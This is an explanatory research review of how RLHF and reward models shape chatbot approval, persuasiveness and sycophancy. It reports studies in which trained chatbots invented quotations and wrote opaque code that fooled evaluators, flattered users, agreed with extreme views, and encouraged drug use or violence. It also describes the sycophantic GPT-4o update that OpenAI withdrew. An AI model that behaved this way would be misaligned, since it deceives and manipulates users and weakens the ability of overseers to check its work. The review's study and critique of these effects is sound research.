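Participants shifted by 10.6 points on average after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Neutral wording also roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with hedged wording, but emphatic wording did not clearly increase them. People moved away from the AI's position in 1,407 cases, 553 of them after hedged answers, 429 after neutral ones and 425 after emphatic ones. There was no control group, so the shifts may partly have other causes, but this doesn't affect the differences between wordings because the same people saw all three.

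The evidence that neutral wording has a larger effect than emphatic wording is weaker than the evidence that hedged wording has the smallest effect. In the statistical model in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, neutral wording added 5.84 points relative to hedged wording, and emphatic wording added 3.42. The 2.42-point difference between them is only about twice its likely standard error.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants trusted "I am sure" more than the medium level of confidence, "I am somewhat sure". This doesn't necessarily contradict the other experiment's result, because "somewhat sure" is a hedge, while the medium level in the other experiment was a plain statement with no sign of doubt. In both experiments, expressing doubt made an answer less convincing. The direct answers that reward models scored higher ("The answer is X") were also plain statements. Removing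 hedges therefore raises the reward score and makes an answer more convincing, but it is unclear whether adding words like "undoubtedly" has any further effect on belief.

Steyvers and colleagues also show why simply removing hedges would be a mistake. They simulated a chatbot that said it was unsure, somewhat sure or sure, depending on how likely it had calculated its answer was to be correct. Readers' confidence then matched the chatbot's accuracy more closely, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

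Confident wording doesn't seem to explain why AI persuades better than people. Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier linked one AI's advantage over human persuaders to its use of extreme words. But when Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans, the AI used fewer extreme words and fewer hedges than the humans did. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage.

### Lists and headings

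Formatting has a smaller effect on ratings than length. In PRISM, answers with one standard deviation more lists, headings and bold lines were rated 1.93 points higher. People also found them slightly more helpful and creative. These estimates hold length constant, so they don't just reflect long answers having more room for lists.

None of the belief experiments described here varied formatting on its own. A list could make an argument easier to follow, or it could make readers less skeptical by making the answer look like a neutral reference text. It could also raise the rating without affecting belief, which would weaken the relationship between reward scores and persuasiveness. This last possibility seems plausible for answer A, which puts its arguments for and against under separate headings.

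Reward scores also vary with subtler aspects of style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing. This typicality correlated with reward scores at about 0.1 on average, and at 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and writing style. Part of a score may therefore reflect which model's writing an answer resembles, regardless of what the answer says.

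### Detail and the number of facts

In written feedback after their conversations, Chen and colleagues detected praise for detail from 32% of PRISM participants and praise for brevity from 12%. But people may be judging detail partly by length. Longer answers seemed more factual and informative to participants, while the number of names and numbers per 100 words, a crude measure of how specific an answer is, had almost no relationship with how informative it seemed.

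More detailed answers moved beliefs further in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. A low-detail answer contained one fact and one cited source, while a high-detail answer contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. With hedged wording as the baseline, the extra detail increased the shift by 3.72 points and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. The paper prints the same average shift for both levels of detail, apparently by mistake, so only its statistical model supports the 3.72 figure. The experiment also can't show which part of the detail mattered, because facts, sources and statistics all increased together, and presumably length did too.

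The study comparing AI and human persuaders is much larger, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people across four experiments. The AI had instructions to persuade by providing information. It changed attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters, and 5.9 more than professional canvassers.

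The AI also wrote far more than any of the debaters. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether length and speed mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote 55 words on average.

The AI's opponents were 43 of the debaters, who had returned after about eight hours of coaching. They had practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied which of their own conversations had worked, and seen what the AI would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 percentage points. When the AI was restricted to slow, brief replies, it tied with them, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

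Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of facts it can deliver. The restrictions cut the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims was also more strongly related to persuasion than the number of words when both were in the same analysis, which suggests that padding alone would do little to persuade people. The 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found that conversations with more claims were more persuasive.

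However, the restrictions changed speed, length and the number of facts at once. A wait of a minute and a half may have bored people or given them time to think of objections. The correlation across 13 groups can't identify the cause either, because the groups differed in many other ways, such as whether the persuader was a human or a machine.

One comparison also fits the explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as they did but was no more persuasive. The number of facts probably matters a lot, but skilled people seem able to make up for having fewer.

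This experiment measured both what people thought of their conversation partner and whether they changed their minds. Restricting the AI's speed, length and use of facts lowered its persuasiveness by 4.2 percentage points. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 11.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Enjoyment fell by 6.4 points and the feeling of being understood by 6.8. Only the rating of how human the partner seemed went up, by 7.5 points.

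That is better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation between liking and belief change would be, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions. A reward score might still not detect the difference, because participants rated a whole conversation with someone who was trying to persuade them, while a reward model usually compares answers to requests for help.

An answer that contains more factual claims is not necessarily more accurate. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly related as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. People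 who reward answers for being informative may therefore reward invented facts too.

Most of the persuasive effect had gone by a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the AI's effect did not fade any sooner than the humans', even though its messages were faster and denser and may have left readers little time to weigh the facts.

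### Why an earlier review found no advantage for AI

These results seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The estimate was g = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's responses.

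Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's lead over debaters in the newer experiments corresponds to a g of about 0.18, and its lead over ordinary people to about 0.33. Both are well above the interval from the meta-analysis.

The studies differed in what they asked the AI to do. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message, and in five of those the messages had fewer than 200 words. A person can take as long as they like to write one short message, and the AI has no room to pile up facts. These conditions remove the same advantages that the restrictions removed in the later contest. Two of the comparisons measured perceived persuasiveness instead of belief change.

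The results behind the average also vary a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. When they analyzed the type of model, the topic and the format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was much higher in conversations than in single messages. But they warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, because it estimates six quantities from 12 results. When they analyzed format alone, they found no significant difference.

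Message length and speed can't be the whole explanation. Even at human length, the restricted AI was more persuasive than a typical human writer. It matched coached debaters, who moved attitudes by 9.7 percentage points, about twice the 4.7 points that ordinary people managed in an earlier experiment. Progress in the models is probably part of the explanation. The meta-analysis covered studies published up to May 2025, which used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the contest used newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. AI can be more persuasive than experts in long conversations today even if older models writing short messages were only as persuasive as the people they were compared with.

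### When nobody asks the chatbot to persuade

The AI in the contest was trying to persuade, but most people ask chatbots for information or advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested whether persuasive features appear anyway, using 6,000 simulated conversations in which language models played both the user and the chatbot. The questions came from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult topics. Another model labelled the chatbot's replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

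Without instructions to persuade, the chatbots used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of replies, followed by framing, in 34%. In popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63% contained a technique and only 23% appealed to logic. The commenters relied more than the chatbots on negative emotions and personal experience, and cited evidence less often. On mental health, the chatbots' most common technique was encouragement.

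A label that fits nearly every reply doesn't distinguish persuasion from ordinary explanation very well. Someone who asks why the sky is blue needs a logical answer, and that answer would count as an appeal to logic. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of a technique doesn't make a message persuasive, and they did not measure anyone's beliefs. But the audit shows that chatbots give reasons and evidence without being told to, and the experiments on detail suggest that such content can change minds.

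Ordinary answers still differ from deliberate attempts to persuade. When the researchers told the chatbots to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose to 77% of replies and framing rose by 18 percentage points. Invitations to reflect on the question, which had been among the most common techniques, fell by about 18 points to 4%. The instruction moved the chatbots away from answers like A in the road-charge example, which leave the choice to the reader, and towards answers like B.

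The table compares the features. An empty cell means that none of these studies measured the effect.

| Feature | Effect on approval or reward score | Effect on belief | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Raises human ratings; some newer reward models penalise padding | Raises confidence that an answer is correct | Moderate: the ratings are observational, and the experiment on confidence also varied the reasons given |
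| Detail | More people praise detail than brevity | Larger shifts and more switches | Moderate for belief, from one experiment that varied facts, sources and statistics together; weak for approval |
| Emphatic wording, compared with neutral | | No clear gain | Weak: one experiment, with a small difference |
| Hedging, compared with neutral | Lowers reward scores, even when the answer is wrong | Smaller shifts and fewer switches | Good for reward scores on factual questions; moderate for belief |
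| Lists and headings | Raise human ratings slightly | | Weak: observational ratings only |
| Number of facts | Ratings of the AI fell when it had to be slower, briefer and less informative | Persuasiveness fell under the same restrictions | Strong for the three changes together; moderate for facts alone |

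## What RLHF does to approval and to readers' ability to spot errors

Researchers can study the effects of RLHF by comparing a chatbot's answers before and after training. Early studies mostly compared how much people liked the answers.

### People prefer the trained chatbot's answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from one of these models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

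The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their success. Adjusting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 percentage points, but the larger of the two still won about 65% of the time.

In an earlier summarization project, labellers had preferred summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their choices. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). They also rated the trained models' summaries as more accurate, meaning that the content matched the post more closely.

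OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on the choices of about 40 contractors and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

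InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. It still sometimes invented facts or accepted a false premise in a question. But approval and accuracy both rose, so RLHF can increase approval without reducing accuracy.

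Anthropic's crowdworkers also preferred models trained with RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used new human choices to test this, because the reward score recorded during training did not reliably predict those choices. This seems to be partly because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

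Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a reward score is optimised too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They generated 100,000 comparisons from it, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimised chatbots against the smaller models while recording the gold reward.

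The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model kept rising. For best-of-n selection, this formula fitted the results well:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

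For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, grows very slowly, from 1.35 with 16 candidates to 3.16 with 60,000. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, showing the best of 16 answers raises the gold reward by 0.90, the best of 147 by 1.00, and the best of 60,000 by only 0.66. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but the chatbot moved much further from its starting point before the gold reward peaked.

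Simple random error in the score can't explain the fall. Suppose the score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above average are then 1 point better on average, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points better. Half of each gain in score is noise, but the average gold reward still rises with the score. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a reward model that is badly wrong about the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

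More preference data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot did not improve the gold reward for a given amount of drift, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

In a later study, the same rise and fall appeared when developers trained a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites that study, along with evidence that combining several reward models, or deliberately scoring answers pessimistically, can reduce the damage.

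Their own contribution is a formula for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the developer could safely optimise further. If it is well above, further optimisation mostly exploits errors in the score.

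The derivation of the formula treats training as a search for the best answer in a set. The quality of the best of N random draws from a bell curve grows roughly with the square root of log N. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the developer has no information about the quality of any others, so the search can't do better than finding the best of those 2M. The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%.

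The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's, so it doesn't account for the ability of real reward models to generalise from one good answer to similar ones. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons generated by a much larger reward model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

In both studies, "true" quality meant the score from a larger reward model, so a confident falsehood counted as a good answer if that model rated it highly. The experiments therefore show how a reward score can diverge from real or simulated approval, but not how approval can diverge from the truth. A developer can detect the first kind of divergence by asking people to judge some new answers, but this check fails if training has also made errors harder for people to notice.

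### Readers accept more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers want, in this case a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time, which is a form of approval. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward and the only one the chatbot receives during training. If people have weaknesses that the training reward shares, a chatbot could learn to exploit them and convince people of false claims.

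The researchers chose two tasks whose answers they could check automatically. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the chatbot had to choose one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems, each supplied with an average of 34 tests. The chatbot's program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem.

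The researchers used two reward models for QuALITY, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the chatbot whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

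Each chatbot had about 7 billion parameters. To judge the answers, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The researchers had dismissed other recruits for low accuracy or carelessness during a trial phase. The readers had the full passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the chatbot before or after RLHF, and none of them judged the same question twice.

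The evaluators rated their confidence that the answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements than for wrong ones.

RLHF raised approval in every setting, but correctness barely changed. The table shows the results for each training reward. The error rate is the share of all answers that evaluators misjudged. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct, counting only questions the chatbot got wrong both before and after training.

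| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The rise of 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY that Wen and colleagues report in their abstract also comes from that reward model.

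Almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers. Accepting more wrong answers raises both approval and the error rate, while accepting more correct answers raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the increase in accepted wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. By this calculation, evaluators accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more correct answer per 100 with the general reward model. In programming, they accepted 14 more wrong programs per 100 and practically no more correct ones. With the task-specific reward model, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer correct ones.

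The researchers judged a modest 250 questions per task, and each false positive rate seems to be based on about 100 of them. At that size, a 24-point rise is about three and a half times its standard error, and an 18-point rise is a little under three times. The programming result is the weakest, because it comes from only ten evaluators and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

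Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people don't explain the results. Laziness doesn't explain them either, because the readers used their full three minutes with both chatbots and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one.

Wen and colleagues also found that the reading chatbot invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant nonsense. In one example, the trained chatbot backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because of the statistics. Before training, the chatbot sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, even when they defended the wrong answer.

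The trained programming chatbot wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original chatbot's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy for the evaluator to find.

The researchers also trained chatbots on the oracle reward, which gives credit only for correct answers. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the training rewards. On QuALITY, the arguments were often unconvincing, which left evaluators unsure. These results suggest that flaws in the training rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors more convincing.

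### Approval that is also a belief

The evaluators on QuALITY had to say which of two answers was true and how sure they were. Their approval was a stated belief about a fact, so the experiment gives some evidence about belief change as well as liking. Someone who prefers answer A about the road charge, by contrast, hasn't said what they believe about road charges.

But no group judged the questions without reading an argument, so the experiment can't show how far either version of the chatbot moved its readers. If people with only the passage would have picked the wrong answer 41% of the time, then with the task-specific reward model, the original chatbot's arguments had no average effect and the trained chatbot's arguments raised belief in wrong answers by 24 points. If they would have picked the wrong answer 65% of the time, the trained chatbot's arguments had no average effect, and the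 original's were so bad that they moved readers toward the right answer. This second case may not be far-fetched, since the original chatbot seems to have contradicted itself often.

The difference between the two versions doesn't depend on this missing control group. Each question had only two possible answers, so when both versions were wrong, they argued for the same wrong answer. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels out whatever readers would have believed without an argument. On QuALITY, RLHF therefore made the chatbot's arguments for the same false claims about 24 points more persuasive with either reward model.

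The programming result is harder to interpret as persuasion, because the two versions wrote different programs with different mistakes, and a mistake that is hard to find is not an argument. But the researchers also compared their training reward with individual judgements of programs. Whether a program passed the two simplest tests correlated at 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Whether the program was correct correlated at only 0.49, so a crude automatic score predicted what people would believe better than correctness did. This suggests that a score can predict beliefs, but the researchers had designed this one to imitate how people check programs. Developers don't usually design reward models to predict belief.

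### The reward model never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products that learned from users' reactions. But they doubt the experiment shows how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

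On QuALITY, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the chatbot's argument, but not the story, so they could not check whether a quotation was real or whether the answer was right. The chatbot received only the start of the story, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as not containing enough information to determine the answer.

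The chatbot therefore usually had to guess, and it could raise its score only by defending the guess well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained chatbots gave the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time. Before RLHF, the chatbot had already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and told the chatbot to reason before answering. Accuracy and the reward score now rose together during training. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

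To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer chatbot and the new instructions but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story seems to explain most of the improvement. When they reran the original code, accuracy had fallen as the score rose, but in this test it did not, so the fall may have depended on the older chatbot or its instructions.

The rerun covered only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues had little computing power. More importantly, nobody read the new chatbot's answers. At 72% accuracy, 28% of its answers were still wrong, and training might have made those more convincing as well as rarer. The critique shows that RLHF can make a chatbot much more accurate on this task when the necessary information is available, but not how it affects the false positive rate.

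The critique is weaker for programming. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the chatbot saw most problems in full, and the reward came from running the program on real tests. The false positive rate still rose by 18 percentage points.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They pointed to earlier studies in which human judges also lacked the full story. They added that common training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also said they had never instructed the chatbot to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

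This defence is only partly convincing. Human judges often can't check everything, and a reward model that imitates them will share that weakness. But according to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in one of those earlier studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The evaluators in the experiment itself had three minutes with the full passage, while the reward models had nothing to check the answers against. Also, a developer who wanted good answers about a text would not hide most of it from the chatbot.

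The original paper also presented its method as standard practice and did not discuss the missing story. A table in its appendix omits the story from the inputs listed for both the task-specific reward model and the chatbot, even though the chatbot saw part of it, so readers could not have worked out what had happened.

### What a reward model can check

The size of the effect on QuALITY is therefore a poor guide to what RLHF does to ordinary chatbots. The mechanism behind the effect is more credible. A reward model that can't check the facts can still score how plausible an answer sounds, and training on that score will make answers sound more plausible whether or not they are true. Human evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted more false answers after this kind of training.

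The early successes of RLHF fit the same explanation. The people who judged summaries for Stiennon and colleagues could compare them with the Reddit posts, and the trained models' summaries became more accurate. InstructGPT also made up information less often after training in tasks where a labeller could check the answer against the supplied text. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose once the reward model had access to the story.

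Many questions that people ask a chatbot come with no text to check the answer against. A reward model without access to a search engine can check the seven figures in answer B on the road charge only against what it learned in training. A reward model that had learned more would catch more false figures, but any it missed could score as high as real ones.

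## Answers that agree with the reader

People often reveal what they think when they ask a chatbot a question. Someone who writes "I'm sure a road charge would fix our traffic, am I right?" has shown which answer they would like. A sycophantic chatbot gives that answer, but it also agrees with someone who is sure the charge would fail. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example that a chatbot is likely to agree whether it is asked if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

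An answer that agrees with the reader can't convert them to its view, because they already hold it. It might have no effect, or it might make their view more extreme or make them more certain of it.

### Stance, extremity and certainty

Suppose a supporter of the road charge moves from 80 to 88 on the 0 to 100 scale after reading answer B. A study that counts only people who switch sides would miss this 8-point shift.

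Average support can also stay the same when a chatbot changes readers' views. Suppose half of a city's residents start at 80 and half at 20, and a sycophantic chatbot moves the supporters to 88 and the opponents to 12. Average support is 50 before and after, although everyone has moved. Researchers can detect this by measuring extremity, the distance from the middle of the scale (50), which rises from 30 to 38. They can also measure how far each reader moved towards the position the chatbot took with them, which is 8 points here.

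Researchers also need to ask separately how certain people are, and to include a control group because extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle. If supporters would have drifted from 80 to 77 without a conversation, a chatbot that left them at 80 made them 3 points more extreme than they would have been.

Agreement can harden a belief even if the reader reasons well. Suppose someone is 80% sure that buses run faster in cities with a charge, and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. When it agrees, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, so the reader becomes 92% sure. But if the chatbot actually agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and the reader should have stayed at 80%. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which this can escalate even for a perfectly rational reader. The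 chatbot's agreement raises the reader's confidence, the reader proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees with that too.

### How far preference data favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. A chatbot's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

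The researchers then looked for a cause in the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the features to predict which answer the crowdworker had picked. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

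Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the scores of sycophantic answers, which agreed with the user, and answers that corrected the user. The preference model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, because the correction included no explanation and the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 candidates according to a similar preference model. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

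Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections to the sycophantic answers, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Their choices therefore show how well people can spot a convincing falsehood they don't already believe. Someone who did believe it might have been more inclined to choose the sycophantic answer.

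Best-of-n selection using the preference model's scores reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the researchers measured. Reinforcement learning on those scores increased two of the three, but some sycophancy was present before this training began, so the preference model can't have been the only source.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since checked more of the data, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They studied Anthropic's crowdworker data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries compare answers with diverse values in mind.

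| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is harmless, such as a preference for answers that agree with correct factual claims. For those claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in each of the first two datasets. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

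Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people generally reward flattery and chatbots learn it from them. They are right that the preference for agreement is modest and depends on whom developers ask, but training can amplify it. If two answers differed only in how much they agreed with the user, a 59% preference would correspond to a score gap of about 0.36. In the formula for the best possible chatbot under RLHF, with β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the pre-training odds of the agreeable answer over the other by about 35. Real training doesn't go that far, and answers usually differ in other ways that can outweigh agreement.

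### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. (Researchers have used a different release of GPT-4o, from March 2025, in persuasion trials.) According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the chatbot's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

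The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem.

The weights a developer gives different signals can determine which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the honest one. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the reward and the thumbs signal for 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points.

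OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only the thumbs signal. The company had also changed how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations and fresher data. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible contributor, but it has not been shown to be the only cause.

The company's checks before the launch had looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy in its launch process and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. A trial that measures approval is poorly suited to catching a chatbot that pleases people too much. OpenAI said in an earlier post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users' approval and complaints don't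 show whether the update changed what they believed.

### Paid annotators and live users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users, while the early reward models learned from annotators paid by a developer. Annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users have a stake in the answer, may have made the claim it should correct, and can leave if the chatbot annoys them. These differences could contribute to the gap between Chatbot Arena's users and Anthropic's crowdworkers on mistaken moral claims, although the two datasets also contain different questions and answers.

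Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that a chatbot can tailor its answer to a user, whose messages reveal who they are. In training, it usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were a partial exception, because they chatted with the model themselves.

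Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models simulating users. In one setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. In another, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users with personal problems, and it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

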